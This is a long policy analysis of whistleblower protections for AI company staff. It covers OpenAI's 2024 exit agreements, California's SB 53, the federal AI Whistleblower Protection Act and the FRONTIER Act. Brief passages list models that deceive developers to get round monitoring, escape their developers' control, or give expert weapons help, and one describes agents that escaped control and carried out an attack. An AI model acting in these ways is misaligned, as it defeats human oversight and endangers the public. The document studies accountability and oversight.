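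The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, alleges four violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The firm says OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. It also says staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and give up the rewards that Congress created for successful whistleblowers.

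The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, make the company tell past and present staff about their rights, fine it for each improper agreement, and order it to correct its culture of secrecy. The SEC had already sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a similar clause in 2015, even though KBR agreed to fix it, and in January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million for breaking the same rule.

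Stephen Kohn, the lead lawyer on the complaint, said it was "not about halting or destroying the development of AI". The SEC would have had no obvious way to halt AI development, because its rule governs the terms of contracts. A fine as large as J.P. Morgan's would have been about 0.02% of OpenAI's valuation of around $80 billion at the time.

Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No SEC order or fine against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public since. The agency may have decided that the May 2024 changes were enough, or may have investigated and closed the case quietly.

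### Questions from senators

Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave the Post a copy of the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, how many employee requests to disclose information to federal authorities it had received since the start of 2023, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. He requested records to support the answers and set a deadline of 15 August.

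Grassley's staff had already asked OpenAI for documents twice in July, and the company had supplied none by the time of the letter, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald (2024). As the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, Grassley could not issue a subpoena on his own. OpenAI told the press that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had cancelled the nondisparagement terms in May. Neither side appears to have published a full reply to the three questions. When Grassley's office promoted his AI whistleblower bill in 2025, it cited the letter as background and mentioned no result.

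Five other senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, had asked in July whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent nondisparagement agreements and stop using tender offers as a threat. According to NDTV, OpenAI replied on 31 July that it would not enforce nondisparagement agreements unless they were mutual. It did not answer the question about tender offers, repeating only that it would not cancel vested equity. In May it had told Vox that former staff had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they now worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

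### OpenAI's pace before and after

OpenAI's release record shows no obvious slowdown from these disputes. The table lists its main releases in the year before and the year after Vox's report.

| Date | Main OpenAI releases |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | DALL·E 3, an image generator, in ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper GPT-4 that accepts longer inputs |
| February 2024 | Sora, a video generator (preview only) |
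| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech |
| **17 May 2024** | **Vox reveals the exit agreements** |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, OpenAI's first model that reasons at length before answering |
| December 2024 | The full o1, and Sora for the public |
| January 2025 | o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 |
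| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |

OpenAI released more models in the second year than in the first. The count is a crude measure because several of these models were small or closely related, but capability also grew quickly. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, and o1, announced four months later, solved about 74%.

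On 28 May, five days after it released its former staff from the agreements, OpenAI announced that it had begun training its next flagship model. It announced the new safety committee at the same time, so it evidently did not intend to wait for the committee's advice before starting.

In late June 2024, during this period, OpenAI postponed the first release of ChatGPT's new voice mode by a month. It said it needed to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, and to prepare its infrastructure for millions of users. Public criticism may have made managers more careful about content, but OpenAI did not mention the disputes, and no published account appears to connect them with this delay or any other. The actress Scarlett Johansson had also complained that the voice assistant imitated her voice, which is at least as plausible a reason for extra caution.

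Before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI employees worried that the schedule was too tight. The Washington Post reported that the company squeezed safety testing into a single week to meet a May launch date it had set itself. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The people who received the employees' concerns had full power to stop work, but they launched on time. Kokotajlo similarly complained that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft rarely seemed to slow anything down.

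The release record is still a weak test of whistleblower protection, since the table would not show a few weeks' delay to an unannounced model. The change was also narrow, because OpenAI gave former employees more freedom to criticise it but kept the confidentiality agreements that covered its technical secrets. Journalists and senators heard more as a result, but they had no power to halt a training run. A law that let current staff give test results to an agency with that power could have a much larger effect, though the events of 2024 provide little evidence of how large.

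The disputes may even have left fewer employees to object to the next rushed launch. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI, about 16 were still there, and he described people "individually giving up" (Fortune, 2024). But many of those who left had stronger reasons than the exit agreements, such as the company's growing focus on products, and some left before the agreements became public.

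The rules on speech certainly changed. OpenAI dropped the nondisparagement clause for most people, which met much of the letter's first request. It did not grant the fourth request. Its January 2026 reporting policy bans retaliation and permits reports to government agencies, but otherwise still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets (OpenAI, 2026).

The disputes also gave lawmakers an example of how an AI company could silence its staff. Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for Grassley's federal bill with Kokotajlo's refusal. The bill would protect reports of serious danger even where no law is broken, as the signatories had wanted. Congress had not passed it when they wrote in August 2026, but by then California had a narrower version in force.

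## What California's SB 53 protects and what a report can set in motion

Most of SB 53 is about transparency. It requires the largest AI companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow that plan, and report certain accidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The whistleblower rules, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code, make up a little under a quarter of the text, according to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. They also help enforce the rest of the Act. When the bill passed, the Center for AI Safety expected California to rely on whistleblowers to find out whether companies were complying (*AI Safety Newsletter #63*).

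### Covered employees and everyone else

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. More companies have probably qualified since.

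Once a company qualifies, its staff can also report dangers from its smaller models. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, stressed this at a hearing on 11 September 2025, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

The Act gives the most protection to covered employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose a critical safety incident is any of the following:

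- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its output), causing death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

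It is unclear how many employees SB 53 covers. LawAI notes that a broad reading would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading might include only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide, and employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report.

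Other employees rely on the older section 1102.5, which protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53. Only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk and the company has broken no law.

| Who reports | The company broke SB 53 or another law | Catastrophic risk, but no law broken |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected |
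| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

Summaries of the Act often get its treatment of contractors wrong. MultiState (2025), a government-relations firm, wrote that the law protects contractors, but legislators had removed them from the bill before it passed. Some contractors might still qualify. LawAI thinks a person who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee.

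The line between covered employees and other staff may matter less than it seems, because a danger often involves a breach of the law as well. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company publicly played down a danger that its own tests had found, a product engineer could report the false statement and describe the danger in the same report. The engineer could not do this if the company had said nothing about the danger.

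### The two kinds of protected report

A covered employee may report that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

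Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that a model expected to kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might not either. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out would also not qualify, whatever its size.

The Act also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) compares this with the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still harmed people. The exclusion could matter because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

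A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion. Without this rule, an employee could have argued that a scandal that cut a company's valuation by $1 billion was itself a catastrophe.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation or a danger, but does not have to be right. Section 1102.5 uses the same test. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers.

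The Act protects covered employees who report a foreseeable danger, so they can speak up before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the bill's final amendments, reported that the Act mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred. It quoted Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, who said that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball. This reading is too strict, because the list of critical safety incidents determines which jobs qualify, not what an employee can report.

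Rosenberg still has a point that the scale of harm is hard to predict. A tester might think, for example, that there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people. The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and no court appears to have ruled on whether a small chance of an enormous disaster is enough.

### Recipients, contracts and the internal process

The Act protects reports that covered employees make to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not define "federal authority", and LawAI and Luskin both doubt whether the term includes members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own accident reports. An employee who reports a violation to that office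 has to rely on section 1102.5 for protection.

Companies may not use a rule, policy or contract to block these reports. If the Act had been in force in 2024, OpenAI could not have used its exit agreement to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. It could still have used the agreement against someone who criticised the company in a newspaper. The definition of a covered employee does not mention people who have already left. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the company and the federal government, which could weaken protection on military projects.

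Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by giving them a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges.

Large frontier developers must also have an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

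This may be the Act's best chance of slowing a project, because directors have the power to stop work. However, the bill's sponsors said in a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for raising concerns. The Act therefore mainly adds a legal duty to keep such a process and to report to the board.

LawAI found that an employee may use the anonymous process if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they also had reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process correctly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the Act if the company fired them. Nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify the reporter, which would be easier if only a small safety team could use the process.

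### What happens if the company retaliates

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

The shift in the burden of proof would help in disputes about motive, such as whether OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for a leak or for his security memo. Under SB 53, he would have needed to show that the memo described a catastrophic risk and contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have fired him for the leak anyway.

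A court can also grant a temporary order before the case is decided. The employee need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. A fired tester might therefore return to work while the model they warned about is still in training, although the company could discipline them for unrelated conduct.

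The financial remedies are less clear. The Act lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins. But Luskin notes that it does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and that it lets companies send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI thinks a successful whistleblower could recover damages under existing law. The Act's $1 million penalties do not apply to retaliation, so the older civil penalty of up to $10,000 applies instead.

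### A tester's report, followed to three recipients

In a hypothetical case, a safety tester at a large frontier developer examines a model with ten weeks of training left. The model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the company's planned safeguards fail in repeated trials. The tester is a covered employee because their job is to assess such risks, and the results give them reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic risk.

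The Act protects the tester if they raise the concern with their manager. The manager can order more tests or take the matter to someone who can pause the run, but the Act does not require the manager to do anything.

If the tester uses the anonymous process instead, the company must give the tester an update after a month. The directors may not hear of the report until much later. If the company briefed them the day before the tester filed it, the next required briefing could be almost 13 weeks away, about three weeks after training ends. The company could tell the directors sooner, and they could then stop the run the same day.

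The tester may report to the Attorney General without telling anyone at the company. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not guaranteeing confidentiality to people who report outside the company. The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline would give the tester some protection, because the law that set it up requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

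The Attorney General can pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The Act sets no deadline for any of this.

The Attorney General can also sue for a penalty if the company has broken the Act, but in this example it may not have. Training a dangerous model is not by itself a violation. The company would violate the Act if its published plan had promised to pause training at this level of capability and it kept training. If the plan promised only to add safeguards before release, the company could finish training and still comply. LawAI concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a company has not broken the law.

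The Act does not protect the tester if they go to the press, even if the danger is imminent. The company could fire them for it, and could sue if they had broken a confidentiality agreement. A journalist cannot halt anything, but bad publicity could give the company a reason to delay.

Going to both the Attorney General and a journalist would weaken the tester's position. The company could argue that it fired the tester for the leak and would have done so even without the protected report.

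### Penalties, and the missing power to stop work

SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or send a required document, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own plan, or if it makes a false statement the law forbids. The penalty section does not mention frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. Whistleblowers can seek court orders to remedy retaliation, which could restore a tester's job but would not pause the model's training or release.

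A report could still cause a delay through the company's plan, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. If the company promises to complete certain tests first, skipping them is a violation that any employee may report. The company must also publish a summary of the risk assessments by the time it releases the model. Managers who expect someone to report a missing test may finish it before launch, perhaps delaying the launch by a few days or weeks.

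But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken a promise instead of postponing a launch, if it accepted the publicity.

A report might also prompt action under other laws. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

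### What lawmakers removed

SB 53 is a much weaker successor to the vetoed SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two in September 2025 and also listed what legislators had cut from SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Earlier drafts of SB 53 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reports it protects | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | All employees, and later contractors too | Covered employees |
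| Dangers they may report | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (March 2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |

According to the digest on LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have let employees report to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner if a company was breaking the law or a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban on retaliation would also have covered a developer's contractors and subcontractors, so an outside firm that tested models could not have punished its own staff for reporting.

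The two bills differed even more in what officials could do with a report. SB 1047 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the Attorney General ask a court for an order, so a tester's evidence could have led a court to block a release. It also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Its penalties would have been larger too. For a hypothetical model with $1 billion in computing costs, the penalty for a first offence could have been $100 million, a hundred times the most that SB 53 allows for one violation.

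Most of the cuts to SB 53's whistleblower section came between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators removed contractors and gave only covered employees the new right to report dangers. They had also broadened the protections since the spring by lowering one threshold, which was then a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

The same amendments narrowed the range of incidents that companies must report. A company must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. This indirectly weakened protection for ordinary employees, because they can report only violations, and a company with no duty to report a theft commits no violation by staying silent about it.

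The Hugging Face incident showed this limit. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A covered employee might still have had the right to report it, because the whistleblower sections cover dangers as well as accidents. An attack by agents that had escaped control fits two of the listed kinds of conduct. But the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

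### The case against the Act and the case for it

Ganz and Koch argue that SB 53 puts the burden of reporting dangers on the wrong people. A company must publish risk assessments, but it need not report the details of a particular danger or update an assessment when it discovers a new one. That leaves individual employees to decide whether to risk their careers by speaking up. Outside evaluators have weaker ties to the company's commercial interests, but a nondisclosure agreement can stop them from warning its board or a regulator.

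They also doubt that the state could understand a report. In a survey of frontier AI staff by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded to support insiders, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually wary, but such a lopsided result still suggests that few employees may file reports. Ganz and Koch see some hope in the Attorney General's plan to hire an AI expert.

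Ganz and Koch also hope that the Office of Emergency Services will set detailed requirements for companies' risk assessments. The enacted text gives little support for that hope, because companies write their own frameworks and the office's only stated power to make regulations is to accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents.

Industry groups opposed the whistleblower section for almost the opposite reason. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that existing law already protected AI staff and drew a clear line at illegal conduct. They argued that a "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test because researchers often disagree about what is risky.

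Existing law leaves out dangers that break no law, so they were wrong that it was enough. But their complaint about vagueness is fair, and LawAI shares it out of concern for employees, who could be afraid to report if they are unsure what catastrophic risk means. A lower threshold, such as a serious danger to even one person, would reduce the guesswork for employees, though it would give companies more reports to worry about.

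Some people defend the law's narrow coverage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would let some of them use the law unfairly against companies. He said the sponsors had taken the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. LawAI sees some merit in concentrating protection on people who work on safety, because their reports are likely to be better informed.

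Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to leave out contractors, though. The Act protects only reports to officials and superiors, so covering a contractor who tests models for biological risks would add little danger of a leak to competitors.

Wiener called the bill "very light touch" at the September hearing and, much like Winter and Bullock, presented it as a way to avoid a harsher reaction after a serious accident. Anthropic supported the bill, including its whistleblower protections, and wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. If so, complying should take careful companies little extra time.

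### What has happened since January 2026

As of early December 2026, no disclosure by a covered employee under SB 53 appears to have become public. Employees may still have made some, since reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public-records requests and companies do not have to publish internal reports.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The yearly report could show whether anyone uses the new right, but it will probably be of limited use for measuring delay. It need not include reports that stay inside a company or come from employees who are not covered, and the Act does not require it to record whether a company postponed anything. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise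 an employee's confidentiality, which may rule out much detail if there are only a few reports.

The first prominent accusation under the Act came from outside the industry. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the rating required safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden capabilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place before release.

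OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

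The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's public documents but could not see the internal tests or the experts' discussions, so an insider could have been very useful. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the release broke the framework could have taken what they knew to the Attorney General, whether or not they worked on safety.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation also did not visibly slow OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

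In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had published a new framework in May, promising to rate each model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. It then published no ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the Act. If the Attorney General proved three violations, the penalties would total at most $3 million. OpenAI could correct the omission by publishing the ratings, without withdrawing a model.

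Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. That month OpenAI, which had originally opposed the Act, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Newsom's office defended the law and told Mission Local that the state had designed it to be updated as threats changed.

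## Other laws, pending bills and company reporting policies

A federal bill before Congress would protect more people than SB 53 and let them report smaller dangers. Like SB 53, it would not let anyone stop a training run or a release. In the European Union, one body that receives reports can take a model off the market, but the EU's whistleblower protections cover few of the people who build the leading models.

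### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would cover a small start-up as well as OpenAI.

A worker could report any of the following:

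- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain a state-of-the-art AI system.

The worker only needs to reasonably believe that one of these has happened. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so a risk to 49 people could qualify. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident and warned a government body. Under S. 1792, that employee would not have needed to name a law that OpenAI was breaking, or to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

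The bill's third category fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. If the bill had been law, he could have raised that concern without having to show that the weakness was illegal. It would not have protected him for sending a document to outside researchers.

The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect workers who report internally to a supervisor or to someone they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. People who testify or help with an investigation would be protected too, but the bill would not cover leaks to the press.

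### Gaps in the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Initiative supports the bill but wants several changes. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. A worker might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could point to almost any response, however superficial, to argue that the report was unprotected.

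This wording could do the most harm to early warnings, which are the most likely to delay a project. If a tester finds a serious danger on Monday and tells an agency on Tuesday, the company has hardly had time to respond, so it is unclear what failure the tester could report. The wording does encourage workers to let their employer try to fix a problem first, but if they wait for the company to fail, the model may already be on sale.

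The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers whose organisation tests a model in partnership with its developer. These researchers might discover that the developer reported only the favourable results, but they are not its employees or contractors. The proposed remedy is to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

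Nor does the bill protect a worker who refuses an unlawful order, though California employees would keep that protection under section 1102.5.

### Remedies and contracts

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision after 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The burden of proof would be much the same as under SB 53.

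This process is slow compared with model development. A tester fired ten weeks before a model's training ended might have to wait until about 16 weeks after it ended to go to court. The Labor Department could act sooner, but Gitau and colleagues want the bill to provide for court orders as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation.

A worker who won their case would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. The bill does not mention equity. The median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, including equity. For a year out of work, that engineer's double back pay would be roughly $1.1 million if equity counted. If it did not, the award would be about half that, little more than a normal year's income.

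No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into private arbitration first. SB 53 does not ban forced arbitration. But Gitau and colleagues point out that, unlike the SEC's rule, S. 1792 does not prohibit agreements that merely discourage reporting. A company could keep a contract like OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement. It could not enforce the contract against a protected report, but an employee who did not know this might still stay silent.

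The bill contains no fine for retaliation either. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, or up to $500 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue. They also propose prison terms for managers who deliberately retaliate. These penalties would give managers a much stronger reason not to punish the tester, but would not penalise them for launching the dangerous model.

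### Progress in Congress

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. A year later, Bill Sponsor's entry, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed no further action.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill that the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. As of early December, the whistleblower protections do not appear to have become law. If Congress does not pass S. 1792 before its session ends in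 January 2027, senators will have to introduce it again.

### Rival bills that override state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have made two other federal proposals. One is the Great American AI Act, which they released as a discussion draft in mid-2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the act would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, with much the same remedies as S. 1792.

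The draft does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a serious defect, because state law already protects most of the relevant staff when they report violations. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the same section the draft's best-thought-out provision, because it covers the whole industry and no contract can waive it. Both descriptions are accurate, but Bullock's criticism matters more for the pace of AI development, because existing rules do the least to reveal dangers that break no law.

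The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expects the greatest effect on frontier laws such as SB 53. Section 1102.5 would survive because it applies to every industry. It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower sections would survive, since they regulate how a company treats its staff. Bullock notes that no earlier law has used the draft's wording. If a court struck those sections down, covered employees in California would lose their right to report a catastrophic risk when no law had been broken, and the draft would not replace it. Bullock also says Trahan's office has signalled that it may strengthen the draft's whistleblower section.

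In July 2026, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in committee. The bill has no whistleblower section. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

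| Proposal | Protects reports of dangers that break no law | Power to stop work | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | None | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No | Courts could order a company to obey the transparency rules | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | No | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend development, release or internal use | Overrides state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |

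The FRONTIER Act and S. 1792 would therefore do much more together than either would alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could halt a project for 135 days with a provisional order followed by one final order, but could act only on dangers that someone reveals. The act would require companies to report incidents, and outside auditors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Employees might notice a danger before the auditors did, or know about one that managers had hidden from the auditors.

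An example with invented figures suggests that the average effect would still be small. Suppose that insiders know of 80% of serious problems and report 20% of those, and that 2% of reports lead to a 19-week halt. The expected delay is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 19 = 0.06 weeks per problem, or less than half a day. If protection raised the share reported from 20% to 50%, the expected delay would be about one day. Almost all of the effect would come from a few long halts, so a company might see no difference for years and then lose 19 weeks.

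*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that members of the public, and so employees, could use the FRONTIER Act's confidential channel for reporting incidents, but argues that they could not keep their jobs afterwards. This is too pessimistic about California. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a federal authority. The Act's override targets state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting and does not mention employee protections, so California's ban on retaliation might survive. If so, a safety tester in San Francisco could safely give evidence to an official with the power to halt training, though a colleague outside the safety team might not be protected.

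In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft bill. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The federal government has already acted without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Anthropic got permission to restore it on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to an October article in Lawfare.

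No insider's report is known to have caused that withdrawal, but the withdrawal shows that a warning to a federal agency could have large consequences even without a statute written for the purpose. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency orders. Officials would have clearer authority than they had in June, but they would have to justify each order in writing and defend it at a hearing if the company asked.

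### New York, Illinois and other states

New York protects AI staff mainly through its general whistleblower law, which covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Ganz and Koch recommend the law's wording as a model for AI laws. The RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower section comparable to SB 53's.

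An engineer in New York can therefore report a danger that a colleague with the same job in San Francisco cannot, unless the colleague is a covered employee or the danger involves a violation of law. The New York engineer must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, except in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

The RAISE Act could make those reports more useful because it places more duties on companies, which gives insiders more violations they can report. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53, and to publish more detailed safety frameworks (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

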